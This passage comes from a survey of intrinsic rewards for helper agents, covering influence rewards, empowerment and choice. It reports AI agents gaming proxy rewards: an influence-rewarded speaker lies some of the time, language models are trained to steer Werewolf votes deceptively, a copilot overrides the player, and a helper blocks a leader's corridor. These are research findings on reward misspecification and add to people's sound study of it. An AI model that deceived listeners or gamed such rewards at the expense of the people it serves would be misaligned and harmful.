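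People also started out wrong about each other. They expected others to dislike being behind more than being ahead, but in their own choices they disliked being ahead more. A helper that took its initial beliefs from what people say about one another would start with the same mistake, while one fitted to people's choices would not.

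## Rewards for influencing what another agent does

An influence reward doesn't require an estimate of what the other agent wants. Jaques and colleagues designed theirs for groups in which agents can see each other's actions but not each other's rewards. To compute it, an agent has to predict how its own choice of action would affect what another agent does. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) compares this reward with its own and points out that the formula has no term for whether the other agent's response benefits either of them.

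### From a counterfactual action to a reward

Suppose agent $k$ acts and agent $j$ then chooses its next action. Agent $k$ works out how $j$ would have acted if $k$ had done something else in the same situation. It replaces its real action with *counterfactual* ones, finds $j$'s action probabilities after each, and averages them according to how often $k$ itself would take each action. The result is $j$'s *marginal policy*, which describes $j$'s behaviour to someone who doesn't know what $k$ did:

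$$p(a^j \mid s^j) = \sum_{\tilde a^k} p(a^j \mid \tilde a^k, s^j)\; p(\tilde a^k \mid s^j)$$

The influence reward is the KL divergence between $j$'s policy after $k$'s real action and this average, added up over all the other agents:

$$c^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{KL}\big[\,p(a^j \mid a^k, s^j)\;\big\|\;p(a^j \mid s^j)\,\big]$$

As with the person by the door, suppose that $j$ goes left with probability 0.9 after one of $k$'s actions and 0.1 after the other, and that $k$ takes the two equally often. Agent $k$ receives a reward of 0.53 bits for either action. Agent $j$ may have gone left because $k$ showed it food there, or because $k$ frightened it away from the right. The reward is the same in both cases because the probabilities are the same.

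Averaged over $k$'s actions, the reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions. To see why, multiply each divergence by the probability of the action that produced it. The product $p(a^k)\,p(a^j \mid a^k)$ is the probability of the pair of actions, which gives

$$\sum_{a^k} p(a^k)\, D_{KL}\big[p(a^j \mid a^k)\,\big\|\,p(a^j)\big] = \sum_{a^k,\,a^j} p(a^k, a^j) \log_2 \frac{p(a^k, a^j)}{p(a^k)\,p(a^j)} = I(A^k; A^j)$$

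where every probability is for the same situation. Mutual information is symmetric and belongs to the pair as a whole. Jaques and colleagues reward the divergence for the single action instead, because it tells $k$ which of its actions had an effect.

The reward also depends on how often $k$ takes each action. If $k$ takes the first action only one time in ten, $j$ goes left 18 per cent of the time on average. The rare action earns $0.9 \log_2 \frac{0.9}{0.18} + 0.1 \log_2 \frac{0.1}{0.82} = 1.79$ bits and the common one 0.04, for an average of 0.21. An action that $k$ takes every time earns nothing, because $j$'s marginal policy is then the same as its response to that action. For example, a helper that always opens the door for people gets no influence reward for doing so, even if they depend on this help.

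The counterfactual step is meant to separate influence from correlation. Two agents may both walk to an apple because both can see it, so their actions are correlated although neither affects the other. Agent $k$ avoids mistaking this for influence by comparing its alternative actions in the same state, with $j$'s memory of earlier steps held fixed. The accuracy of the comparison depends on how well $k$ estimates the probabilities of $j$'s actions.

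### The experiments in Cleanup and Harvest

Jaques and colleagues first checked the influence reward in a small test. One agent was trapped in a box, and another could either open the box or eat apples, which never ran out. With only the task reward, the second agent never opened the box. With the influence reward, it opened the box in 88 per cent of runs, usually within the first few steps. Opening the box was probably the only way it could change the trapped agent's behaviour much, so the test doesn't show that the reward favours helpful influence over other kinds.

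The main experiments used groups of five agents in Cleanup and Harvest. Collecting an apple gave an agent a reward of 1. Agents could also fire a beam, which took 1 from the agent firing it and 50 from anyone it hit. The baseline was A3C, a standard learning algorithm at the time, trained on the task reward alone. The researchers searched over settings for each method, ran each setting with five random seeds and reported the best setting. The table gives the whole group's final reward under each method, including the inequality penalty of Hughes and colleagues for comparison.

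| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| A3C, task reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Inequality penalty | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a learned model of others | 392 | 588 |

In the first experiment, only some agents earned an influence reward. These influencers acted first in each step and computed their reward directly from the other agents' policies. In a second baseline, agents saw everyone's actions but earned no influence reward. Seeing the actions helped, but adding the reward eventually helped more.

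Jaques and colleagues then watched recordings of high-scoring groups to see how influence had led to cooperation. In one Cleanup group, the only influencer was a purple agent. The other agents wandered about while they waited for apples to grow, but the purple agent moved only when it was going for an apple. It gained influence because agents that couldn't see the orchard could tell from whether it was moving whether an apple had appeared.

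The score of 190 came only partly from rewarding influencers. In the best Cleanup setting, the agents that were open to influence also earned a reward for responding to it, which gave them a reason besides the apples to follow the purple agent. The later experiments dropped this extra reward.

The second experiment added a communication channel. At every step, each agent chose one of nine symbols in Cleanup or one of seven in Harvest, and all the other agents received it at the next step. The influence reward was used only to train the choice of symbols, and the agents learned their movements from the task reward alone. In Cleanup, the best setting gave the task reward zero weight in training the symbols, so the agents learned to communicate from the influence reward alone.

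An agent's influence was above its own average in fewer than 10 per cent of steps, and in those steps the listener's next action depended strongly on the symbol it had received. Agents trained with the influence reward also paired particular symbols with particular actions more consistently.

Jaques and colleagues then compared how much messages influenced each agent with how much task reward it earned, across 100 combinations of settings and seeds. The correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. These results are consistent with the messages being useful to listeners, but an agent that has trained well may both earn more and respond more to messages, so the correlation doesn't show that listening caused the higher reward.

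In the third experiment, agents no longer had access to each other's policies. Each had a *Model of Other Agents*, a second branch of its own network that predicted everyone's next action from their previous actions and what the agent could see. The model learned by comparing its predictions with what the others did next. The agent computed its influence by feeding in the actions it could have taken and comparing the predicted responses.

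Predictions are less accurate for agents out of sight, so an agent earned reward only for influencing agents it could see. Jaques and colleagues note that this might encourage agents to stay close together, which they consider reasonable because people also seek company. A helper rewarded the same way would have a reason to follow people around whether or not they wanted it to.

To check whether the model accounted for the gain, the researchers trained other agents to make the same predictions without rewarding them for influence. These agents scored higher than plain A3C but lower than the influence agents. The results are more mixed than the paper's claim to have surpassed the previous best scores, because each version of the influence reward beat the inequality penalty in only one of the two games. The version with a learned model, the one relevant to a helper among strangers, scored 588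 in Harvest, compared with 750 for the penalty.

Group totals can also mislead. In Harvest, a group scores highly if one agent never learns to eat, because the others then find it easier to avoid stripping the orchard. Jaques and colleagues, like Hughes and colleagues before them, discarded such runs. They also trained agents directly on the group's total reward. These agents scored well as a group but divided the reward very unequally. In Cleanup, every such group that scored more than 20 had at least one agent that received no reward. When the researchers weighted the totals by equality, the influence agents still scored higher than their baselines.

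In *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023) used a newer learning algorithm to rebuild the version with a learned model. In Cleanup, it did only marginally better than the task reward alone, and about as well as a curiosity reward for finding things the agent can't yet predict. Agents that could see each other's rewards did better than either. In Harvest, most of the methods performed similarly.

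The rebuild trained for a million steps or less, whereas Jaques and colleagues spent between 20 and 350 million steps just raising the influence reward to its full weight. The rebuilt version is therefore weak evidence about how influence agents turn out after long training. But curiosity did just as well, which is a reason to doubt that the early gains come from anything specifically social.

### Whether influential messages must help the listener

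Jaques and colleagues accept that an agent may influence another in ways that aren't cooperative. They argue that influence through messages doesn't have this problem, for three reasons:

1. Nothing compels a listener to act on a message, so it can ignore any message that is no use to it.
2. The listener learns how to act only from its own task reward, so it will respond to a message only if responding brings it more of that reward.
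3. The same agents meet repeatedly, so a speaker that sends unreliable messages will lose its influence.

If all of this is true, a message that influences a listener must contain information that helps it.

The first premise is plausible for symbols but false for most other actions. A person can ignore what a helper says about a door, but can't walk through the door while it is shut. The argument therefore covers the second experiment but not the first or third. Even with messages, a listener has to learn which ones to ignore, and a listener that has stopped learning will keep responding as it did before.

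The second premise compares responding to a message with ignoring it, not with having no speaker at all. Suppose a speaker fires its beam at anyone who stays in the orchard after it sends a certain symbol. A listener that leaves avoids a loss of 50, so the symbol is useful to it, but it would be better off if the speaker didn't exist. The communication experiment didn't use the influence reward to train movement or firing, so agents had no reason to fire the beam to gain influence. A design that rewarded influence through both speech and action would give them that reason.

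Repeated meetings limit how much a speaker can lie, but honesty still isn't the speaker's best policy. Suppose a listener is cleaning the river and can't see the orchard, which has apples 30 per cent of the time. If the listener goes to the orchard, it gains 1 if there are apples and loses 1 if there aren't, so without messages it stays at the river and earns nothing.

An honest speaker calls out exactly when there are apples. The listener then earns 0.3 on average, and the speaker earns 0.88 bits of influence. A second speaker does the same but also raises a false alarm in two out of every seven cases when the orchard is empty, so it calls out half the time. The listener's average falls to 0.1, which is still above zero, so it keeps listening. The speaker's influence rises to 1 bit, the maximum with two choices. The listener would stop responding only if the false alarms went above three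 in seven. No matter how often the two meet, a speaker that cares only about influence does best by lying some of the time.

It also matters whether the listener can check what it hears. If the speaker falsely reports apples, the listener finds out at the orchard, but if the speaker falsely reports that there are none, the listener stays at the river and sees nothing to contradict the message. A learner that sometimes explores at random would eventually discover the error, but a person who gets one chance at the apples would not.

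Jaques and colleagues say their result may not hold in a one-off meeting, where a speaker has no influence to lose. A perfectly rational listener that knew the speaker's interests would still have some protection against being misled. In Crawford and Sobel's 1982 theory of "cheap talk", less information passes between two parties as their interests diverge, because the listener knows not to believe everything. But real listeners often rely on habits they formed with other speakers, who may have been more honest.

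The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the paper's. If the listener is still learning from its own reward and can find out whether it was misled, it should do no worse by listening to the messages than by ignoring them. It may still get much less reward than it would have with an honest speaker.

### Language models that learn to move votes

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to play One Night Werewolf, a game in which players talk and then vote on who is secretly the Werewolf. The model played the Minion, who knows the Werewolf's identity and wins if the Werewolf escapes. It picked another player as a target and earned reward when the others' votes went to that player and away from the Werewolf. The other players were ordinary language models that did not change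 during training.

All five models that the researchers trained got better at steering votes towards a chosen target, but by very different amounts. The rate at which votes landed on the target rose by 28.7 per cent for a DeepSeek model and by only 2.1 per cent for Qwen3-4B, which improved least. The DeepSeek model's team also won 48 per cent more often. Four repeated runs with another model all showed gains, ranging from 7 to 26 per cent.

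These listeners were free to ignore the Minion, as the first premise requires, and they lost by believing it. They couldn't learn from the loss, so the result doesn't refute the argument for listeners that do learn. It shows that freedom to ignore a message gives little protection by itself. This matters especially for language models, because a deployed model often doesn't update after each conversation.

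The Minion's reward also differed from an influence reward because it specified which way the votes should move. A second experiment by Zhang and colleagues came closer to the counterfactual method. In the game Avalon, players vote on whether to approve a proposed team. The other players voted once without hearing the trained model's message and again after hearing it, and part of the model's reward came from the change in votes. Success rates rose for all five models, by 10.6 to 21.3 per cent. Comparing the two votes measured the model's influence directly instead of predicting it, which is possible with programs because the same listener can face the same situation twice.

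Trying to influence others can also hurt the speaker's own side. Zhang and colleagues gave untrained models extra instructions in the game of Werewolf, where villagers try to find the werewolves among them. As a villager, Qwen3-4B won 21 per cent of its games with no extra instructions, 12 per cent when told to plan how to influence the others, and 34 per cent when told both to work out who was who and to plan its influence. The researchers suggest that persuasion without accurate beliefs spreads mistaken suspicions. The effect isn't general, because for three of the other models, planning influence alone helped slightly more than working out the roles alone. The paper is unfinished, and a training curve elsewhere in it is a placeholder.

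### Influence on states and returns

The next action is only one of the things about another agent that a designer can reward influencing. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, used *transfer empowerment*, which measures how much one agent's actions could affect what another agent perceives some steps later:

$$\mathcal{E}^{T} = \max_{p(a^k)} I(A^k; S^j_{t+n} \mid s_t)$$

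Here $S^j_{t+n}$ is what agent $j$ perceives after $n$ steps. As with ordinary empowerment, only potential influence counts, so an agent can score highly if it could affect another agent but doesn't.

The researchers built an adversary for a simple dungeon game that tried to increase its own empowerment, reduce the player's, and maintain transfer empowerment over the player. Transfer empowerment had a weight of 0.1, against 0.5 for each of the other two aims, and was included to keep the adversary within reach of the player. In one level, the adversary could step on triggers that fired arrows at the player from a distance. Transfer empowerment was highest on and around those triggers, where the adversary could do the most harm, because an arrow reduces the player's health and the player perceives the change.

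In another level, the adversary pushed the player into lava and blocked the way out. When it could also heal the player, it did so to keep them alive in the lava, too weak to escape. This behaviour came from the three aims together, and when the adversary's own empowerment was given less weight, it let the player die. The study was exploratory and made no quantitative comparisons, but it shows that keeping someone within reach can serve an agent that is trying to harm them.

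*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020) and *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions* (2022) apply the same maximisation to the other agent's next action. This removes an oddity of the original influence reward, which gives nothing to an agent that takes the same action every time. In the example at the start of the section, such an agent still has a potential influence of 0.53 bits, because the other agent would respond if the first agent did something else. A helper rewarded for potential influence could therefore open the door every time and still earn the reward.

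Other designers measure the effect on the other agent's next state instead. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds this effect to a reward that the whole team shares. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, compared it with a second measure that also takes account of whether the new state is a good one. For two agents, the first measure is

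$$\log \frac{p(s_2' \mid s_1, s_2, a_1, a_2)}{p(s_2' \mid s_2, a_2)}$$

which is positive when agent 1 has made agent 2's next state $s_2'$ more likely. The second, which they call the *value of interaction*, is in essence

$$\left(1 - \frac{p(s_2' \mid s_2, a_2)}{p(s_2' \mid s_1, s_2, a_1, a_2)}\right) V_2(s')$$

where $V_2(s')$ is the reward that agent 2 can expect from then on. (The full version also discounts this term and adds agent 2's immediate curiosity reward.)

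Suppose agent 1 stands on a switch that holds a door open. Agent 2 gets through with probability 0.9, compared with 0.45 averaged over everything agent 1 might be doing. The first measure gives 1 bit wherever the door leads. The second gives 5 if the room beyond is worth 10 to agent 2, 0 if it is worth 0, and −5 if it is worth −10. The second measure therefore distinguishes showing someone food from driving them into danger, which the original influence reward does not.

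Wang and colleagues tested both measures in mazes where two agents had to hold doors open for each other. One maze had four rooms, with a reward in only one, and only two of the six switch-door pairings helped the agents reach it. After 7,400 rounds of training, agents using the first measure still treated the three inner doors alike. Agents using the second had singled out the two useful pairings, and they performed better. In a simpler maze where every interaction was useful, agents using the first measure learned faster.

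Agents trained with Jaques and colleagues' reward for influencing each other's actions didn't learn to solve the simpler maze in the time allowed, even with a curiosity reward added, while agents trained with either of the new methods did. The influence reward probably failed because standing on a switch changes where the other agent can go but not which way it tries to go.

When agents were trained with the value of interaction, each had access to the others' rewards and value functions, and all of them shared one team reward. A helper for a person would need to estimate $V_2$ from the person's behaviour, which again means guessing what the person wants.

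### Influence on beliefs

Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reward an agent for predicting what others believe. Each agent has explicit beliefs about certain facts, such as which of two landmarks is the target. It also predicts the beliefs of every other agent, and its intrinsic reward is the average prediction error with the sign reversed:

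$$r_{\text{ToM}} = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \text{error}(\hat b_i,\, b_i)$$

Here $b_i$ is agent $i$'s actual belief and $\hat b_i$ is the prediction. An agent can raise this reward by watching others more closely, or by acting so that their beliefs become easier to predict. Oguntola and colleagues intend both, and give communication as an example of the second. But the reward gives no reason to correct another agent's mistake, because an agent who is certain of a falsehood is as easy to predict as one who is certain of the truth.

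They tested it in a game where two cooperating agents try to stay near a target landmark without revealing to an adversary which one it is. When the cooperating agents had the reward, their average score rose from 2.21 to 2.76 and the adversary's fell from −15.17 to −17.78. When the adversary had the reward instead, its score rose to −14.01 and the cooperating agents' fell to 1.64. The results are preliminary, with one simple environment and five random seeds. Still, whichever side had the reward scored higher and the other side scored lower, as one would expect from a reward for understanding others that has no term for their welfare.

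*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) rewards a speaker only for moving listeners' beliefs towards the truth. The agents play a version of the game Among Us, in which crewmates try to identify an imposter who is killing them. Before and after every message, each crewmate is asked whom it would vote for. A crewmate that speaks earns reward if the others become more confident about the real imposter. Raising a listener's probability for the real imposter from 0.5 to 0.9 would count in the speaker's favour, and lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 would count against the speaker. The KL divergence between the listener's old and new beliefs is 0.53 bits in both cases, so a reward based only on that divergence would treat the two messages the same.

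Training also rewarded the listeners for naming the right imposter after each message, which gave them a reason to work out which messages to trust. The crewmates won twice as often as those trained by standard reinforcement learning, and over three times as often as untrained models more than four times their size. They learned to accuse suspects directly and to give evidence, and they remained effective against imposters that adapted to them.

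This design meets the conditions of the useful-message argument better than the original experiments did. The speaker can't gain from false alarms, and the listener learns from the imposter's true identity instead of from a task reward that may come much later. Both advantages depend on having the imposter's identity available during training. Crewmates don't need it afterwards, but a designer can use the method only for questions whose answers are known in advance.

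## Rewards for increasing what another agent can do

An empowerment reward depends on how much the modelled agent could affect by acting. Unlike the reward for Sarkar and colleagues' crewmates, it doesn't require an answer known in advance or an estimate of what that agent wants.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment in 2005. They defined it as a *channel capacity*, a term from communication theory for the most information that a line such as a telephone cable can carry. The agent's actions go into the line, and the state of the world $n$ steps later comes out:

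$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n} \mid s) = \max_{p(a^n)} \big[\,H(S_{t+n} \mid s) - H(S_{t+n} \mid A^n, s)\,\big]$$

Here $a^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions, and $n$ is the *horizon*. $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable in bits. The first entropy measures how varied the outcomes are. The second is subtracted to remove the variety due to chance, which remains even when the actions are known.

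In a deterministic world, the second entropy is zero. The first is largest when all reachable states are equally likely, so empowerment is the logarithm of their number. Suppose a person in a closet can reach two cells within three steps, and opening the door raises this to eight. Their empowerment rises from 1 bit to 3. Six extra cells would add only 0.08 bits for someone who could already reach a hundred. A helper with this reward therefore gains most by freeing people who can barely move.

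Empowerment falls when actions have random outcomes. Suppose a person can step left or right, and each step takes them to the intended cell nine times in ten and to the other cell otherwise. They can still reach both cells, but their empowerment is 0.53 bits instead of 1. If they landed in one of the two cells at random whichever way they stepped, their empowerment would be zero.

Effective empowerment keeps both entropies but uses the agent's actual behaviour in place of the maximum. Choice usually keeps only the first. On the random floor, a person's entropic choice is a full bit, because the measure counts varied outcomes whether or not the person's actions caused them. The three measures also require different knowledge of the modelled agent:

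| | Its actions | Its policy | Horizon | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | every action open to it | not needed | a fixed number of steps | needed, or exact rules for how states change |
| Effective empowerment | the actions it takes | samples of its behaviour | a random number of steps, usually small | not needed |
| Choice | not needed | reflected in the states it visits | a fixed number of steps | not needed |

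### Companions in games

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton used empowerment to control a computer-game companion in 2016. Du and colleagues report that the method combined the player's empowerment, the companion's own, and the companion's transfer empowerment over the player. The same three quantities later drove the dungeon adversary, which tried to reduce the player's empowerment. In 2017, Salge and Polani proposed a variant that replaced the companion's influence over the person with the person's influence over the companion. This term gives a robot a reason to stay responsive to the person it serves.

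### Assistance via Empowerment

Du and colleagues regarded this earlier work as mainly conceptual and set out to test the idea on real people. They describe a person trying to get down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. One robot could carry the person through, while another could clear a path and let them walk. Their method, Assistance via Empowerment, aims for the second kind of help. The helper's reward adds the person's empowerment to the general requirements of the task:

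$$R = R_{\text{general}} + c\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s)$$

where $c$ sets the weight on the person's empowerment.

Computing empowerment takes too long for a helper that learns alongside a person, so Du and colleagues devised a fast but rough substitute. They simulate several random action sequences from the current state and give the helper a bonus equal to the variance of the final states. This variance can be higher where empowerment is lower. Two equally likely end points ten cells apart have a variance of 25 but offer only 1 bit of empowerment, while ten equally likely cells in a row have a variance of only 8.25 but offer 3.3 bits. The substitute also assumes that randomness affects every state about equally.

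In the first experiment, a simulated person in a grid headed straight for a goal, but blocks that only the helper could move stood in the way. The helper could see the person and the blocks but not the goal. Du and colleagues compared empowerment with goal inference from a list of candidate goals. Because the grid was small, they could also estimate empowerment more directly, by sampling 1,000 runs and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct final arrangements. The table gives success rates over 100 trials, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

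| Helper | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the true goal | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Variance substitute | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |
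| Helper told the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

Goal inference failed when the helper pushed a block onto the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the helper no further evidence, and neither made progress. An empowerment helper would have moved the block because it was restricting the person. The comparison somewhat understates how well goal inference would work, since a real person would probably have pointed or complained. But because the empowerment helper ignores the goal, it took nearly twice as many steps as goal inference with the right candidate goals when the person was in the centre.

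The second experiment used Lunar Lander, a game in which a player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A learned copilot could override the player's commands. It observed the craft's motion and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the landing site. Its empowerment bonus was the variance in the craft's final position over ten random runs.

Du and colleagues first tested the copilot with flawed simulated pilots. One pilot, which took a wrong action 30 per cent of the time, landed successfully in 12 per cent of games when flying alone, 9 per cent with an ordinary copilot and 31 per cent with the empowerment copilot. The two copilots did about equally well with a pilot that kept repeating its previous action.

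Twenty people then played 50 games with each copilot. They landed successfully in 17 per cent of games with the ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with the empowerment copilot, a statistically significant difference. They also agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier. They rated their control higher with it, at 4.7 against 3.6 out of 7, but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. The empowerment copilot slowed and steadied the craft, but took away some of the player's control over the side thrusters.

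Both copilots also earned reward for landing in the right place, so the study isn't a pure test of helping without a goal. The bonus had a weight of 0.001, chosen after a search over many values. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A craft that has landed can no longer reach the many positions open to it in the air, so a copilot that mostly pursues this bonus has a reason to prevent the landing the player is attempting.

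### Choice as a substitute

Franzmeyer and colleagues wanted a helper that could learn by watching, without a simulator or a list of the other agent's possible actions. They call the modelled agent the *leader* and measure its choice in three ways:

$$DC_n(s) = \big|\{s' : P(S_{t+n} = s' \mid s, \pi_L) > 0\}\big|, \qquad EC_n(s) = H(S_{t+n} \mid s, \pi_L), \qquad IC(s) = H(\pi_L(\cdot \mid s))$$

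*Discrete choice* counts the states that the leader could be in after $n$ steps under its policy $\pi_L$. *Entropic choice* is the entropy of those states, so likely states count for more than unlikely ones. *Immediate choice* is the entropy of the leader's next action, and equals entropic choice over one step if the environment is deterministic and every action leads to a different state.

The person by the open door who goes right nine times in ten has a discrete choice of 2. Their entropic choice is 0.47 bits, which equals their effective empowerment because the two measures agree in a deterministic world. Discrete choice is closer to maximised empowerment. A Boltzmann-rational leader takes every action with some probability, so in a deterministic world its empowerment is the logarithm of its discrete choice. Immediate choice is the easiest of the three to compute. It is also the oddest,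 because it is low for a leader that knows exactly what it wants, even when many routes are open.

The leader and the helper share a world, so the helper could increase the variety of future states by moving at random. To prevent this, Franzmeyer and colleagues compute the leader's choice with the helper's actions held fixed. In the grid experiments, the helper builds a table of how often each state follows another for each position of the helper, and uses it to look $n$ steps ahead.

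They tested immediate choice in two larger games. In the first, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The researchers trained a cooperating pair, froze one of them as the leader and trained a new partner on the leader's immediate choice alone. The leader earned about as much reward as with a partner trained on the leader's true reward. Beforehand, the leader's immediate choice had also tracked its success. With a cooperative partner, the leader's immediate choice was 55 per cent of the maximum and it collected 94 per cent of the available reward. With a random partner, the figures were 19 and 4 per cent.

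In the second game, tag, three helpers tried to protect a leader from three pursuers that had learned to chase it together. Helpers rewarded for the leader's immediate choice, with a small penalty for leaving the arena, protected the leader better than helpers trained on the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that this is because choice changes at every step, while the leader's reward changes mainly when a pursuer catches it. If so, choice worked better because it is easier to learn from, which doesn't imply that it better describes what the leader wants.

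In both games, the helpers' reward used the leader's real policy. In a third, non-spatial test, a helper handed out three types of resource to two consumers, each of which wanted only two of the types. Consumers failed to get what they wanted in 34 per cent of attempts with random allocation, 8 per cent with a helper trained on their true preferences, and 7 to 8 per cent with one trained on any of the various measures of choice.

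### The helper that blocks the corridor

Franzmeyer and colleagues' smallest experiments show most clearly how the reward can go wrong. They first trained a leader to fetch an apple while the helper moved at random, then froze the leader's policy and trained the helper. They tested horizons $n$ of 1, 3 and 12 steps and helper discount factors $\gamma$ of 0.1 and 0.7. In the layout with the switch, the helper learned to hold the door open with longer horizons and the higher discount factor. With a short horizon and the lower discount factor, it did nothing useful and the leader never got the apple.

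In a second layout, called the Dead End, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a narrow corridor. The leader could fetch it without help, so the helper only had to keep out of the way. With a short horizon and a high discount factor, the helper walked to the corridor's entrance and stayed there, so the leader could not reach its apple.

The helper did this because a leader in a dead end has few possible next moves, and a reward with a one-step horizon counts only those moves. A high discount factor makes the helper give weight to the steps that the leader would later spend in the corridor. Suppose the leader has 2 bits of choice at each step outside the corridor and 1 bit inside, and is two steps away from entering it for good. With $\gamma = 0.7$, blocking the corridor raises the helper's total discounted reward from 5.0 to 6.7. With $\gamma = 0.1$, it raises the total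 only from 2.21 to 2.22, so the helper has almost no incentive to block it.

A long horizon removes the helper's incentive to block the entrance. In this grid, 12 steps are enough for a leader in the corridor to reach every open cell, so a helper standing in the entrance would reduce the leader's choice by cutting off some of those cells. With a long horizon and the high discount factor, the helper moved to a distant cell and let the leader pass. The outcomes were the same for discrete and entropic choice, in all ten repetitions of each setting, and when the leader and helper learned together from scratch.

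Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran the code for Assistance via Empowerment in both layouts. The helper opened the door only with horizons of 2 to 5 steps, and left the corridor clear only with horizons of 1 or 2. Only a horizon of 2 worked in both layouts, and the original setting of 10 failed in both. The researchers suspect that the variance substitute caused these failures, because it includes some of the helper's own empowerment. A helper rewarded when the leader obtained the apple always succeeded.

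These worlds are tiny, but a designer would find it hard to detect the failure from the reward alone. The helper in the corridor earns more reward than one that stands aside, and it observes nothing that would mark the leader's failure to get the apple as a loss. The researchers could choose a good horizon because they knew where the apple was.

### Learning effective empowerment from experience

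Random rollouts become less informative as a world grows, because most random sequences of actions don't lead anywhere interesting. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) replaces them with an estimate that a neural network learns from experience. The helper maximises

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, I(a^H_t; s^+ \mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $a^H_t$ is the person's action and $s^+$ is a state some random number of steps later. Near states come up more often than distant ones, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ the gap averages about ten steps. The sum gives the helper a reason to bring the person to places where their actions will matter later. In a test with a helper that considered only the current step, performance was much worse.

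The method, Empowerment via Successor Representations, works as follows:

1. The helper and the person act together, and the program stores the states and both agents' actions.
2. The program draws moments from the store and pairs each with a state that really followed it. States that followed other moments serve as decoys.
3. One network, $\phi$, learns to pick out the true later state from the current state and both agents' actions. Another, $\phi'$, learns to do so without seeing the person's action. A third, $\psi$, encodes the later states for comparison.
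4. The helper's reward is the difference between the scores that the two networks give to the later state:

$$r = \big[\phi(s, a^R, a^H) - \phi'(s, a^R)\big]^{\top} \psi(s^+)$$

5. The helper adjusts its policy to earn more of this reward, and the process starts again.

This kind of training is called *contrastive*, because the networks learn by telling true pairs from false ones. After enough of it, each score approximates the logarithm of how much likelier a later state is than usual. Subtracting one from the other leaves the effect of the person's action:

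$$r \approx \log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R)} + \text{constant}$$

Suppose a person goes left and right equally often, and ends up beyond the door with probability 0.9 after going right and 0.1 after going left. If they go right and end up beyond the door, the ratio is 0.9/0.5 and its logarithm is 0.85 bits. In a locked room where both actions lead to the same place, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero.

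The experiments first repeated Du and colleagues' block-moving task. With two blocks, the new method eventually did as well as Assistance via Empowerment but learned more slowly. With more blocks, up to ten, the new method did considerably better, while Assistance via Empowerment did worse than a helper that acted at random.

The second test was Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate human players took the person's place, and the helper passed it ingredients and dishes. The reward inference baseline estimated the cook's reward from its behaviour.

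| Kitchen layout | Successor representations | Reward inference | Assistance via Empowerment | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method won in every layout, but reward inference was a weak baseline. It did no better than a random helper in two of the layouts and much worse in the third, so beating it is little evidence of how well a good goal-inferring helper would do. The new method's gains over random help were about a fifth in Asymmetric Advantages, a third in Cramped Room and two fifths in Coordination Ring. The helper had learned to follow the cook's lead. In one recorded game, it waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full.

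The method doesn't need a simulator, but it must observe what the person does, which is easier in a game than in a kitchen. The researchers warn that a helper that can restrict its own observations could find ways to earn the reward without helping. They support their choice of reward with a theorem that links effective empowerment to the person's own reward under strong assumptions, but the study had no human participants.

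### Programming assistants that stop at a decision

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied effective empowerment to assistants that suggest code while a programmer types. These assistants often start well but continue past the point where the programmer's intent can be predicted. A programmer who accepts a long suggestion then has to fix the part based on a wrong guess. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that would write the obvious code and stop when a decision came up.

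They treat each *token*, a word or piece of a word, as an action by the programmer. The programmer's effective empowerment at a given point is the mutual information between the next token $\ell_{n+1}$ and the future text $\ell^+$, given the text so far:

$$I(\ell_{n+1}; \ell^+ \mid \ell_{1:n}) = H(\ell_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n}) - H(\ell_{n+1} \mid \ell^+, \ell_{1:n}) \le H(\ell_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n})$$

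Empowerment can't exceed the entropy of the next token, so someone typing predictable text has little of it. Ellis and colleagues make a rough estimate of the entropy from a single sample by taking the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model assigns to a token the programmer wrote.

Training examples come from finished programs. The method cuts a program at a random point and looks at what the programmer wrote next. It keeps the longest continuation whose total improbability stays under a threshold $\eta$:

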